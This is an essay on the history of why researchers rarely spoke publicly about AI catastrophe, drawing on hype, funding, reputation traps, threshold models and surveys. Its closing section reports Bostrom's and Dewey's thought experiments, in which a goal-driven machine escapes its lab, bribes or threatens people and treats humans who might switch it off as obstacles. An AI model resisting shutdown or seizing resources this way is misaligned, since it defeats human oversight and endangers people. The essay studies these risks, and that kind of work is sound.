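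Much of the hostility to Warwick had nothing to do with catastrophe. The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) attacked him for a study that claimed watching television could raise IQ, and found fewer than 50 of the more than 300 papers he was supposed to have written. It also quoted Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex, who in early 2000 had compared him with the people who once strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers. The Register, which had been mocking Warwick since 1999, is not a neutral source, but a researcher could easily have shared these objections and still thought that machines might one day take over.

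Complaints about harm to other people are better evidence of a reputational motive. The Register reported moves to drop Warwick from the British Association's list of spokespeople because many of his peers felt he was damaging the serious study of AI. In The Register's *Waking up to Warwick*, a former colleague accused him of ruining the Reading department's reputation. A graduate of the department told the paper that a job interviewer who had read Warwick's books refused to believe cybernetics was a real subject. The graduate planned to remove the word from his CV. These are anonymous letters to a hostile outlet, but they suggest a plausible reason for researchers to enforce a norm like this. When someone makes wild predictions, his colleagues' reputations suffer too, which gives them a reason to stop him.

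The protest did not stop Warwick from giving his lectures, and by 2019 he was an emeritus professor at Reading and deputy vice-chancellor for research at Coventry University. In the interview with Archives of IT, he remembered "hassle" from a group at Sussex who wrote about his publicity machine. He said this had been his sixteen-year-old daughter, who sent photocopied notes to newspapers. He still described a possible future in which people cannot switch off a network of AI systems and lose first control and then their lives. The protest may have had more effect on junior researchers who saw it, since they had no professorship to protect them, but none of them seems to have left an account.

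### Genetically modified food and the Principles of Robotics

Many robotics researchers worried that public resistance would wreck their work, according to Michael Szollosy, who studies public attitudes at Sheffield Robotics. When he started, his colleagues gave him one question to answer, why people are afraid of robots. In Robohub's *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* (2016), he wrote that researchers were "desperate to avoid" the battles over genetically modified food. British newspapers had begun calling modified crops "Frankenstein foods" in the late 1990s, and shoppers across much of Europe came to reject them despite reassurances from the scientists who worked on them.

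The same comparison appears in the UK's Principles of Robotics. In September 2010, two of the country's public funding bodies, the research councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities, brought together fourteen roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and others to discuss how robots should enter society. The group included Whitby, Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England, and Margaret Boden, who had also sat on the AAAI panel. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints what the group produced.

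The group wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots with five rules for the people who make and use them. First, designers should not build robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Second, humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law. Third, robots are products and should be safe and secure. Fourth, designers should not use an illusion of feelings to deceive vulnerable users. Fifth, it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

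Winfield recounted the drafting in a blog post (Winfield 2011, in *Machine intelligence*). The draft went to the British robotics community in February 2011 and to a European robotics meeting in Sweden in April. *New Scientist* carried an article about it in May. Winfield called the wording a "negotiated compromise" and was not entirely happy with some details.

Alongside the rules, the group issued seven messages to the profession, in which it was frank about public image. The second message is that bad practice hurts everyone. According to the commentary, if roboticists ignore colleagues who seem determined to be extremist or irresponsible, they could end up like the scientists who work on modified crops, "where nothing they say in the press has any consequence". The seventh commits roboticists to contacting journalists about erroneous stories. Boden and colleagues explain that science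 reporters do not want to look foolish, so a quiet word can usually correct an outrageous claim and discredit its source. They add that such a campaign had succeeded once before, in the late 1990s, but do not say whom it was aimed at. Warwick was attracting much publicity in those years, and Whitby was one of his critics, but that does not prove that Warwick was the target.

In their messages, the roboticists tried to manage what the public heard, but they did not recommend silence. The group thought there had already been fear-mongering, but that some concerns about robots were legitimate. It promised to address obvious public concerns, including those raised by science fiction writers, and to work with philosophers and social scientists. Szollosy likewise concluded that researchers should talk to the public early, before opinions harden. British roboticists learned from the quarrel over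 genetically modified food to speak more, but in measured terms.

The principles still give little attention to loss of control. The commentary on the second rule calls robots "just tools", built to achieve goals that humans specify. It does mention that robots may learn and adapt, so that designers sometimes have to think ahead, and that owners sometimes have to supervise the robots' users. But the rules do not address Wiener's 1960 warning that the makers of a learning machine might not be able to think far enough ahead.

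### Robohype and the memory of the winters

Winfield (2011) made the fullest case that exaggeration endangered the field. *Robohype and why it's bad for robotics* imagines an engineer who comes home after thirty years on a desert island and reads in the science press that robots can think, feel and love. The engineer looks up the research behind the headlines and finds good work by good people, but no robots that do any of those things. Most readers never look up the research, so each exaggerated story widens what Winfield called the expectation gap, the distance between what people think robots can do and what they can do.

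He then argued that if people believe roboticists have already solved a hard problem, a proposal to make modest progress on it looks dull. Researchers feel pressure to promise more, and solid proposals lose out to fantasy projects. These fail, and sooner or later the funding bodies notice and close their robotics programmes, as had happened to AI in the 1990s.

Two years later, at the first UK workshop on robot ethics, Winfield (2013) extended the argument in *A crisis of expectations*. Robotics lacked accepted benchmarks, he added, so a team could spend three years building a robot that nobody could show was better than the old ones. That made it easy for researchers to promise too much and hard for anyone to hold them to account. He reminded his audience of the mathematician James Lighthill's report, which he said had led to the almost complete cancellation of British AI research in 1974.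 He did not think a robotics winter was certain. The British government had just named robotics one of eight strategic technologies, and European funding looked healthy.

Nearly all of this concerns hopeful exaggeration, but it also applies to frightening claims. Someone who warns that robots will soon take over is also saying that robots will soon be extremely capable. A funding body that believes the warning may expect results researchers cannot deliver, and a public that believes it may demand limits on the research. Winfield said that the press presented most robots as either wacky or scary, and he considered both kinds of story part of the problem.

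Researchers had worried about inflated expectations for decades. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* quotes the opening of a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the field's leading conference in 1984, at the height of a commercial boom. The speaker said that people who had been in AI for more than about four years were deeply uneasy and feared that high expectations would "eventually result in disaster", by which they meant another collapse of the field.

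For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019, asking what they made of this history. The chapter on promises uses 14 of the interviews, mostly with people who had long experience. These interviewees said that hype could harm their research because people might expect, or fear, more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win grants.

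Some of Galanos's interviewees described how people avoided the name of a discredited field. One, whom Galanos calls Theodore Prover, recalled that in the 1980s the British government's Alvey programme put a lot of money into AI but called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because of the damage left by Lighthill. AI researchers hated the label, Prover said, "but we still took the money". Another interviewee, who could choose the title of her master's degree around 2000, picked informatics because artificial intelligence sounded old-fashioned.

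People remembered the AI winters differently. A retired researcher who had been at Edinburgh in 1972 thought that Lighthill's report had less effect than people claimed, and that rivalry among Edinburgh's AI departments was more to blame. A man who had studied AI in the early 1990s, supposedly during the second winter, had not noticed one. Galanos concludes that the AI winter is partly a convenient fable that hides steady work done under other names. Even so, a researcher who has heard for twenty years that overpromising nearly destroyed the field will be wary of big claims, whether or not the story is true.

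Galanos's interviews took place after the public warnings of 2014 to 2017, so they cannot show directly what people thought in 2005. The questions in this part of the thesis were about promises and funding, with extinction at most in the background. The interviews are good evidence that British researchers saw hype as a threat to their funding, but weak evidence that this is why anyone avoided talking about catastrophe.

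They also cast doubt on the idea that memory of the winters made researchers cautious about every kind of grand claim. One roboticist told Galanos about a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. His technical colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices, but the university's internal reviewers would not approve the proposal unless he did. Winfield, too, thought it had become almost compulsory to overpromise in grant applications. The winters had given researchers reason to distrust both hopeful and catastrophic claims, yet even those who dreaded hype kept making hopeful claims when a grant depended on it. No ordinary robotics grant required anyone to predict disaster.

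### Military money and training

Roboticists in the United States had a different funder to consider, the military. In *The Ethics of Killer Apps* (2010), the political scientist P. W. Singer gives seven reasons why people find it hard to discuss the morality of new weapons, and one is money. He quotes Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas, who thought the US military's research agencies paid for a lot of valuable work but described a slippery slope that a number of his colleagues had gone down.

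Kuipers described a researcher who starts with a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, the researcher has students to support, and the programme officer asks only for a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal, there is less money for pure research, but the agency can pay for applications that the military needs. The researcher then regularly visits commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. Ten or twenty years later, the researcher looks back on a younger self and thinks, "How naïve."

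In Kuipers's account, researchers' opinions change a little with each grant, so no one is hiding what they think. That makes it hard to distinguish protecting funding from honest disbelief. After a series of such grants, a roboticist might sincerely say that the work raises no serious moral problem, but might have said something else if the money had come from elsewhere. Kuipers was talking about weapons, though, and nothing he described involved machines escaping human control.

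Singer's other main explanation is that roboticists weren't trained to discuss ethics. One robotics professor told him that the subject was hard to discuss without "a philosopher's hat, which I don't have". Another wrote to rebuke him for troubling students by asking them to think about the ethics of their work. Singer pointed out that a young doctor with a moral question could turn to a professional code, while a robotics student had none. The Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its annual budget for ethical, legal and social questions, but very few other fields did anything similar.

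Outsiders who might have raised the question also had trouble getting funding. Singer described a representative of a major foundation who found cyber-security interesting but said the board had not yet decided whether the subject was important, and might know in three or four years. He concluded that anyone studying ethics or policy was better off starting new projects on old problems. In 2010, superintelligence was still a very new problem for grant committees.

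Singer also cites a survey that looks like strong evidence of indifference. Kendall Haven asked the field's top 25 stakeholders, chosen by its trade association, whether they foresaw "any social, ethical, or moral problems" in the continued development of unmanned systems. Sixty per cent answered with a simple no, which Singer called an ostrich attitude.

The 60 per cent amounts to 15 of 25 people. The association that picked the 25 represents the unmanned vehicle business, and Haven released the results at one of the association's events in San Diego in October 2009, so the sample probably leaned towards people with something to sell. They were asked about drones and similar machines, not about extinction or machines more intelligent than people. The answer those 15 gave is still remarkable, because armed drones were already killing people in Pakistan and it did not take much foresight to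 see the moral problems. People who could not see a difficulty there were unlikely to bring up a more speculative one. But the survey shows a lack of interest in ethics generally, and we cannot tell from it whether those 15 people were protecting their business or had never thought about it.

The habit of leaving such questions out lasted well beyond Singer's paper. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that computer science had never had a culture of assessing the possible harms of new technologies in its publications. It also found no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. A computer scientist who leaves a section on dangers out of a paper may just be following the usual format, without fearing the public or funding bodies. This habit probably explains more of the silence than the dramatic cases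 do.

### Japan, and the years before the winters

Japan should provide a test of this view, because its popular culture has long had friendly robots, most famously the boy hero Astro Boy. If Western roboticists kept quiet because they feared a public raised on *Terminator*, we would expect their Japanese colleagues, who had less to fear, to have discussed the dangers more freely.

If fear of the public was the main reason researchers avoided talk of catastrophe, roboticists in Japan, where the public was friendlier to robots, should have spoken more frankly. The little evidence available suggests they did not, at least in popular books about Japanese robotics, where Geraci found no apocalyptic themes. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Geraci was looking for hopes of salvation through machines as much as for warnings, and a public that likes robots may never ask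 about the danger. Japanese laboratories also depended on government and corporate money, so they had funding to protect whatever the public thought. There seems to be no study comparing how often Japanese and Western roboticists talked about losing control of machines, so the comparison remains inconclusive.

Turing noticed the reluctance in 1951 and Good in 1965. The first AI winter began only around 1974, and the public dispute over genetically modified food came more than twenty years after that. Neither event can have caused the reluctance, though both may have strengthened and prolonged it.

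A broader concern for reputation could predate the AI winters. Good's remark suggests that by 1965 the subject already belonged to science fiction, and a scientist might have avoided it for that reason alone. *AI Risk Skepticism* proposes that many researchers suffer from "Terminator-aversion", treating any mention of risk from AI as Hollywood pseudoscience. The organisers of the Stanford symposium in 2000 evidently expected a similar reaction when they assured readers that Kurzweil and Moravec were not crackpots. Researchers could feel this embarrassment without worrying about grants, and it fits the early dates of their avoidance better than the winters do.

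### The duty to correct exaggeration

Roboticists who called journalists could say they were doing their job. Winfield called it an ethical duty to society as well as to the profession. Surveys of public attitudes to robots help shape policy, and respondents who picture a film robot may steer that policy badly. Overestimating what machines can do can also be dangerous in itself. One of Winfield's examples was the unrealistic promise of military robots with an artificial conscience. Scientists who don't correct a claim they know is false share the blame for what people do because of it.

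This is a strong defence of Winfield in particular, because he applied the duty to his own field. He blamed roboticists for describing their machines in human terms, and asked them to stop overpromising in their proposals and to favour more measured ones when reviewing other people's. He also didn't avoid the subject of machine intelligence. In 2011 he joined a public debate called "Rise of the Machines", which considered whether artificial intelligence should be feared. Afterwards he argued that a machine that behaves intelligently really is intelligent, which helps Warwick's case more than that of his critics.

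The duty covers false statements about existing machines, but not everything that researchers did to protect the field. If a newspaper reports that a robot has feelings, a roboticist can correct the mistake. Good and Wiener, however, were writing about what later machines might do, so no fact about the robots of 2011 could correct them. An honest reply to such a warning is an argument about the future, with its uncertainty stated. The British AI society had told its members' critics that its researchers did not make such arguments.

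It is also doubtful that caution served the field's interests. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* suggests that openness could stabilize AI's reputation and might bring in more money. That was harder to see in 2000, when many colleagues of the one British professor who talked constantly about a machine takeover saw him as a joke.

Privately discouraging a reporter from running a story is the hardest practice to defend. If the reporter drops the story, readers do not learn why the roboticist thought the claim was wrong, or whether he had any worries of his own. The practice may well keep silly stories out of the paper, and most of the stories probably were silly.

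## The view that researchers kept private worries to themselves

The remaining explanation for the silence is that some researchers worried about machine catastrophe but kept it to themselves. This is hard to test, because a roboticist who calls a newspaper to stop a story about a robot takeover would tell the reporter the same thing whether he thought the story was nonsense or privately feared something like it. The evidence has to come from researchers who later admitted their worries, colleagues who repeated what they were told in confidence, or questionnaires filled in privately. A little of each exists, and it suggests that some researchers did hide an interest in the subject, but the most famous researchers who changed their minds describe a different experience.

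### How an opinion stays hidden

Preference falsification means stating in public a view that one does not hold in private, because honesty would cost too much. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. He defined a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and wrote the choice of what to say in public as a sum:

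$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the private preference and y is the one the person declares. R is the benefit of being known to hold y, which grows as more people publicly agree with it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when y equals x. People misstate their views when doing so raises R by more than it lowers N. Kuran left out how much people care about the outcome, because one person among thousands hardly affects it. A worried roboticist could reason the same way, since giving one interview would not make the world noticeably safer but might well lose them a grant.

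Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that the others reject it. In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) trace the concept to work by Katz and colleagues in 1931 and give the example of students who drink heavily because they overestimate how much other students drink.

Preference falsification and false beliefs about one's peers can each occur without the other. If ten researchers confess their fears to one another and then tell reporters there is nothing to fear, they are falsifying their preferences but know what their colleagues think. A researcher who assumes that only she has doubts, decides they must be silly and drops the subject has told no lies, but she may be wrong about her colleagues. Ross and Wang think the difference affects how norms end. Falsified support can collapse almost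 overnight once people see that honesty has become safe, whereas false beliefs about one's peers usually fade slowly unless a source that everybody trusts corrects them.

Ross and Wang report Kuran's view that people who keep expressing an opinion they don't hold sometimes come to believe it, which spares them the discomfort of pretending. A roboticist who spent twenty years laughing off questions about *Terminator* may have had private doubts at first and later lost them.

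The philosopher Huw Price, then at Cambridge, used the term "reputation trap" for a subject so discredited that taking it seriously damages a scientist's standing. His example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen at around room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and the field became widely known as bad science. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) reprints his 2015 essay on the trap and describes how it persists. Scientists outside the field avoid it for fear of losing their reputations, and nobody listens to the scientists inside it because they have already lost theirs. New evidence then makes no difference, since no respected scientist will look at it.

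A reputation trap can exist without anyone hiding an opinion. A physicist who has never read a paper on cold fusion, for example, has no informed view to hide. If machine catastrophe was a similar subject, most researchers in 2005 may never have thought about it long enough to become worried.

Cold fusion is an awkward example, because a subject can deserve its bad reputation. In *Why Evolution Is True's Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a blogger replying to Price pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that the process ought to produce. Price accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but denied that this was a reason to refuse to look at the evidence. He and his colleagues also acknowledged that far more fringe proposals had failed than succeeded. They argued that science usually sorts good ideas from bad ones eventually,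 and that a delay of a few decades is tolerable for most subjects but might not be when the subject is a real catastrophic risk.

### A hundred researchers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how groups behave when their members differ in how many others must act before they will. He used the example of a crowd that might riot, but meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make it. Researchers face such a choice when they decide whether to voice an unpopular worry.

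Suppose 100 researchers all have some private concern about machine catastrophe. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak in public before he or she will. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99.

The researcher at 0 gives an interview, which prompts the researcher at 1 to speak. Once those two have spoken, the researcher at 2 does too, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

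If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the researcher whose threshold is 1, the researcher at 0 still gives the same interview. But everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so the other 99 keep quiet.

The group's average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but a journalist would report an alarmed profession in the first case and one crank among sensible colleagues in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". One field can debate a worry openly while another stays silent, even if their members hold nearly identical private opinions.

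The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of the group whose threshold is r or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have spoken by step t. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the spread stops at the first point where F(r) = r. The result does not depend on one oddly placed person. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the equation settles at about 4 speakers. If it is 13, virtually everybody ends up speaking. The average researcher is no braver in the second group, which just has slightly more variety, and so a few more people who are willing to go early.

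This example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured roboticists' thresholds, and it is hard to see how anyone could. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), the legal scholar remarked that people probably do not know their own thresholds, and that many who joined the Iranian Revolution were amazed to find themselves doing it. Real groups are also less sensitive to small changes in membership than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity. One of the researchers with a threshold of 2 might speak slightly early, and the chain would start again.

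The history of the field fits the model in one respect. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers, and the people who warned early about machines mostly had secure positions. Wiener and Warwick were professors, and Joy was the chief scientist of a large company. Hardly anyone followed them. Other researchers may have shared the worry but been waiting for a few more people to speak, or it could equally be that most did not share it at all. The model predicts silence in both cases, so only evidence about what individual researchers thought can distinguish them.

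### "A bit flakey"

Price became involved with the subject of machine catastrophe through plans for what became the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he was discussing in the spring of 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, because serious risks might be neglected for reasons of reputation.

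The founders decided to use Cambridge's ample prestige. Price describes the centre as a reputational counterweight that would lend the university's good name to neglected subjects until it became clear which of them deserved study. When the university announced the plan that November, it likewise hoped to give the issues the "academic respectability" they deserved.

Price made the same point to a reporter in 2012. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that the danger from AI "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward in the "respectable scientific community". Recollections from 2022 would be weak evidence by themselves, but hindsight cannot have shaped this remark, which he made more than a year before the famous warnings of 2014.

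Price's description of how other people saw the subject is good evidence that it had a poor reputation, but not that AI researchers were secretly worried. Price is a philosopher, and he had a reason to stress the subject's neglect, since that was the argument for founding a centre. In 2017 the centre held a workshop that included several scientists whom the organisers called mavericks, who described the damage to their reputations in fields such as nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and AI risk. Because these scientists had already spoken up, they could describe what happened to them, but not how many colleagues had kept quiet to avoid the same damage.

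Price (2023) thought the problem persisted after the subject became famous. He complained that the *Washington Post* had called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and had quoted critics who thought people warning about it sounded more religious than scientific.

### The postdoc and the professor

Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a blogger's account of the early 2017 meeting, describes a talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, one of the best received of the event. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

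If the story is true, it combines both kinds of concealment. Each man hid what he was doing, which is close to preference falsification, and each was wrong about the other, which is pluralistic ignorance in a group of two. As a result, the two people best placed to help each other wasted time avoiding each other.

But the story is at least third-hand. The speaker told it, the blogger repeated it, and neither man is named, partly because the conference discouraged reports of who said what. The story also suits a talk about breaking a taboo so well that there is reason to be suspicious of it. And it concerns an interest in research. A person can find AI safety fascinating, or think it a promising field to enter early, without worrying about extinction.

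The blogger noticed a second reason for caution, which is that social pressure may have worked in both directions. He joked that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players and only happened to be near the session on superintelligence, a cover story that would have been useful only if some embarrassment remained. But he also thought the conference had done a great job of making everyone aware that everyone agreed on the value of safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". When prestigious people applaud a call to break a taboo, a sceptic in the audience has a reason to clap as well, so the pressure that once hid worry could later have hidden doubt.

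McAllester, a member of the AAAI panel, expected a singularity, although the subgroup he chaired wanted to reassure the public. Chairs do not always agree with their committee's advice, so he was not necessarily misrepresenting his views. He was hardly keeping them secret either, since Fortnow reported them on a blog. The case shows that a collective statement can hide disagreement among the people who produced it without any of them lying.

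Love's source insisted on anonymity, as we would expect if speaking openly was risky, but mentioned a fear of losing credibility rather than a fear of the machines.

### Bengio and Hinton

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, who had both helped to create deep learning, began to warn publicly about catastrophe. Neither said that he had been worried all along. Such a statement would have been strong evidence that researchers had kept their worries private.

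In an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he began research in 1986 and for most of his career did not think about harmful uses of his work, because the results were so far from human abilities. When he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, he understood the arguments intellectually but still believed the field was on a good course. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

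Yoshua Bengio's explanation is that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. A researcher who accepts the argument for danger has to ask whether a whole career has contributed to something terrible, and will be tempted to dismiss the thought or look for a reassuring argument. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to acting well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

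Kuran's equation does not cover this kind of silence, because a person who falsifies a preference knows what that preference is. Bengio describes someone who avoided forming the opinion in the first place, so he had nothing to confess to a colleague or write on a secret ballot. Concealment from oneself might explain much of the field's behaviour, but it is even harder to detect than concealment from others, and critics can allege it of anyone who disagrees with them. Bengio said that people on both sides, himself included, should look for the biases behind their certainty.

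Bengio also gave a plainer reason, which was that he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that nobody could design safety measures for systems so unlike the existing ones. These are Ng's reasons, and Bengio says he believed them. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by the time of the essay he put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence. In April 2023, soon after signing a public letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, he said that his opinion had changed and that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier (quoted in Matuschak, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*).

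Hinton gave a similar account, telling *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further off, but no longer did. Matuschak notes that Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak openly about the risks, which suggests that a job at a large company does restrain what a researcher says. But from what Hinton said, his worry was recent, and he had not been hiding an earlier one.

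All such testimony is doubtful because it relies on memory. *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, summarises Kuran's work on the revolutions of 1989 and describes how people who switch sides late will claim they always opposed the old regime, even if they had not. The same temptation exists in any field where a once embarrassing opinion has become respectable. A researcher who says today that he was privately worried in 2005 is claiming foresight, without having to claim much courage or admit to much cowardice.

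Bengio and Hinton both said that they had been wrong, and Bengio called himself short-sighted. This makes them more believable than someone who claims to have known all along. They may still have a motive to tell the story this way, because a scientist who changed his mind when the evidence changed looks better than one who saw the danger for years and said nothing. Bengio's timeline supports his account. If fear of his colleagues had been holding him back, he should have felt freer to speak as the subject became more respectable in the years before 2022, but he dates the change to a few months when the machines improved.

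### What researchers told surveys

An opinion survey is roughly equivalent to Kuran's secret ballot, so if researchers were hiding serious worry before 2014, they had little reason to hide it when answering one.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran one of two surveys that predate the famous warnings. They questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones. The sample was small and came from a conference for people who wanted to build such machines, so we can infer little from it about the wider field.

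The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. The sample combined people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, 29 of whom answered. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that someone had built a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity.

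| Effect on humanity | Average probability, all 170 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% |
| On balance good | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% |

The most-cited researchers were less worried. Muehlhauser, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, reported that on average they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent and of an "on balance good" outcome at 40 per cent. The other 141 people must therefore have averaged about 20 per cent for catastrophe.

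Readers soon misread these figures. In *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, DaveS7 repeated a newspaper's statement that 18 per cent of the experts believed a superintelligence would unleash a catastrophe. But the 18 per cent is the average probability that the 170 respondents gave. Each of them could have thought catastrophe unlikely but possible, or a few could have been nearly certain of it while many gave it no chance.

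The survey is evidence that leading researchers did not regard catastrophe as impossible, which is more than most of them were saying in public. It does not show that the profession was frightened. Eight per cent is a high chance for the end of humanity, and few engineers would keep quiet about the same chance that a bridge would fall down. But respondents had to assume that the machine existed, and someone who expected it in 2090 could answer 8 per cent and feel no urgency. Some may never have thought about the risk until they had to give a number. And 71 of the 100 most-cited researchers did not reply, presumably including some who thought the question too silly to answer.

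A Slashdot commenter also pointed out that people who think AI research is very dangerous tend not to become AI researchers, so a survey of the field leaves them out. The field would then be quiet about the danger even if nobody in it were hiding their worries. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a later survey found that some AI researchers do think the research is dangerous.

That survey is also the best test of pluralistic ignorance, because it asked researchers for their own opinions and for their guesses about everyone else's. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing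 one of five 20-point bands. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, and the analysis covers only them. They made up about 5 per cent of everyone who met that standard, and Americans and Twitter users were over-represented.

Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed commented that they would have accepted milder wording. Twenty-three per cent agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible and also expected their field to do more good than harm in future. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers.

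If pluralistic ignorance were strong, researchers would have greatly underestimated how many colleagues agreed with statements like these, but they did not do so on the importance of AGI. Their guesses were divided in much the same way as their opinions, and Michael and colleagues concluded that researchers knew the subject was controversial. They also wrote that very few issues were noticeably more controversial than respondents expected, and the two they named were about linguistic theory and built-in assumptions in language models. If researchers had badly underestimated how many colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible, the statement about catastrophe should have been named too.

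By 2022 people had been arguing about these questions in public for eight years, so researchers had had plenty of chances to learn what their colleagues thought. How accurately they guessed their colleagues' views that year doesn't show how well they would have guessed in 2005, when a postdoc had much less evidence of what colleagues thought.

The same respondents were badly wrong about other things. They guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues believed scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 per cent did. They guessed that about half wanted more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences, but 82 per cent did. Michael and colleagues suspect that loud voices on social media had distorted people's impressions. The few respondents who were completely confident in their guesses missed by an average of 21 percentage points, slightly more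 than those who were less confident.

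## The public warnings of 2014 to 2017 and how researchers answered them

Two months before Love's article about roboticists who would not talk to him, one of the best-known AI researchers signed a warning in a British national newspaper. Over the next nine months, a physicist and two billionaires gave similar warnings to much larger audiences. Reporters began asking researchers for a public position on machine catastrophe, which they had rarely needed before.

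### Nine months of warnings

The Independent ran the article on 1 May 2014 and named only Stephen Hawking in the headline. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, used the film *Transcendence* to introduce their warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. The others were physicists: Hawking, Max Tegmark of MIT and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, also of MIT.

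They argued in The Independent that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and that a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as Good had pointed out in 1965. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but the long-term effects depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". They thought experts were preparing for AI roughly as if humanity, told that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades, had replied that it would leave the lights on. They saw little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four. Tegmark had co-founded one of the four, so he was partly appealing for his own cause, but Good had made a similar complaint long before any such institute existed.

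Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had surveyed researchers with Müller, made the longer argument that summer in his book *Superintelligence*. He started from the premise that a machine's intelligence is separate from its goals. In a passage quoted in Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014), Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. He thought it was probably easier to build one whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi.

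Such a machine is dangerous because it can produce more digits with more computers, which take matter and energy, and because people who might switch it off are an obstacle. Bostrom's colleague Daniel Dewey applied the same reasoning to a machine that only answers engineering questions. Suppose someone presses a button to reward each right answer, and the machine's goal is to get as many presses as possible over the whole future. Its best plan may be to get out of the laboratory, perhaps by bribing or threatening somebody, and turn much of the Earth into equipment for pressing and guarding the button. Humans would then be among the main remaining threats to its plan.

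Neither machine acts out of hatred, but both examples depend on a machine that pursues one goal without limit and is capable enough to do so. Nobody had built such a machine by 2014.

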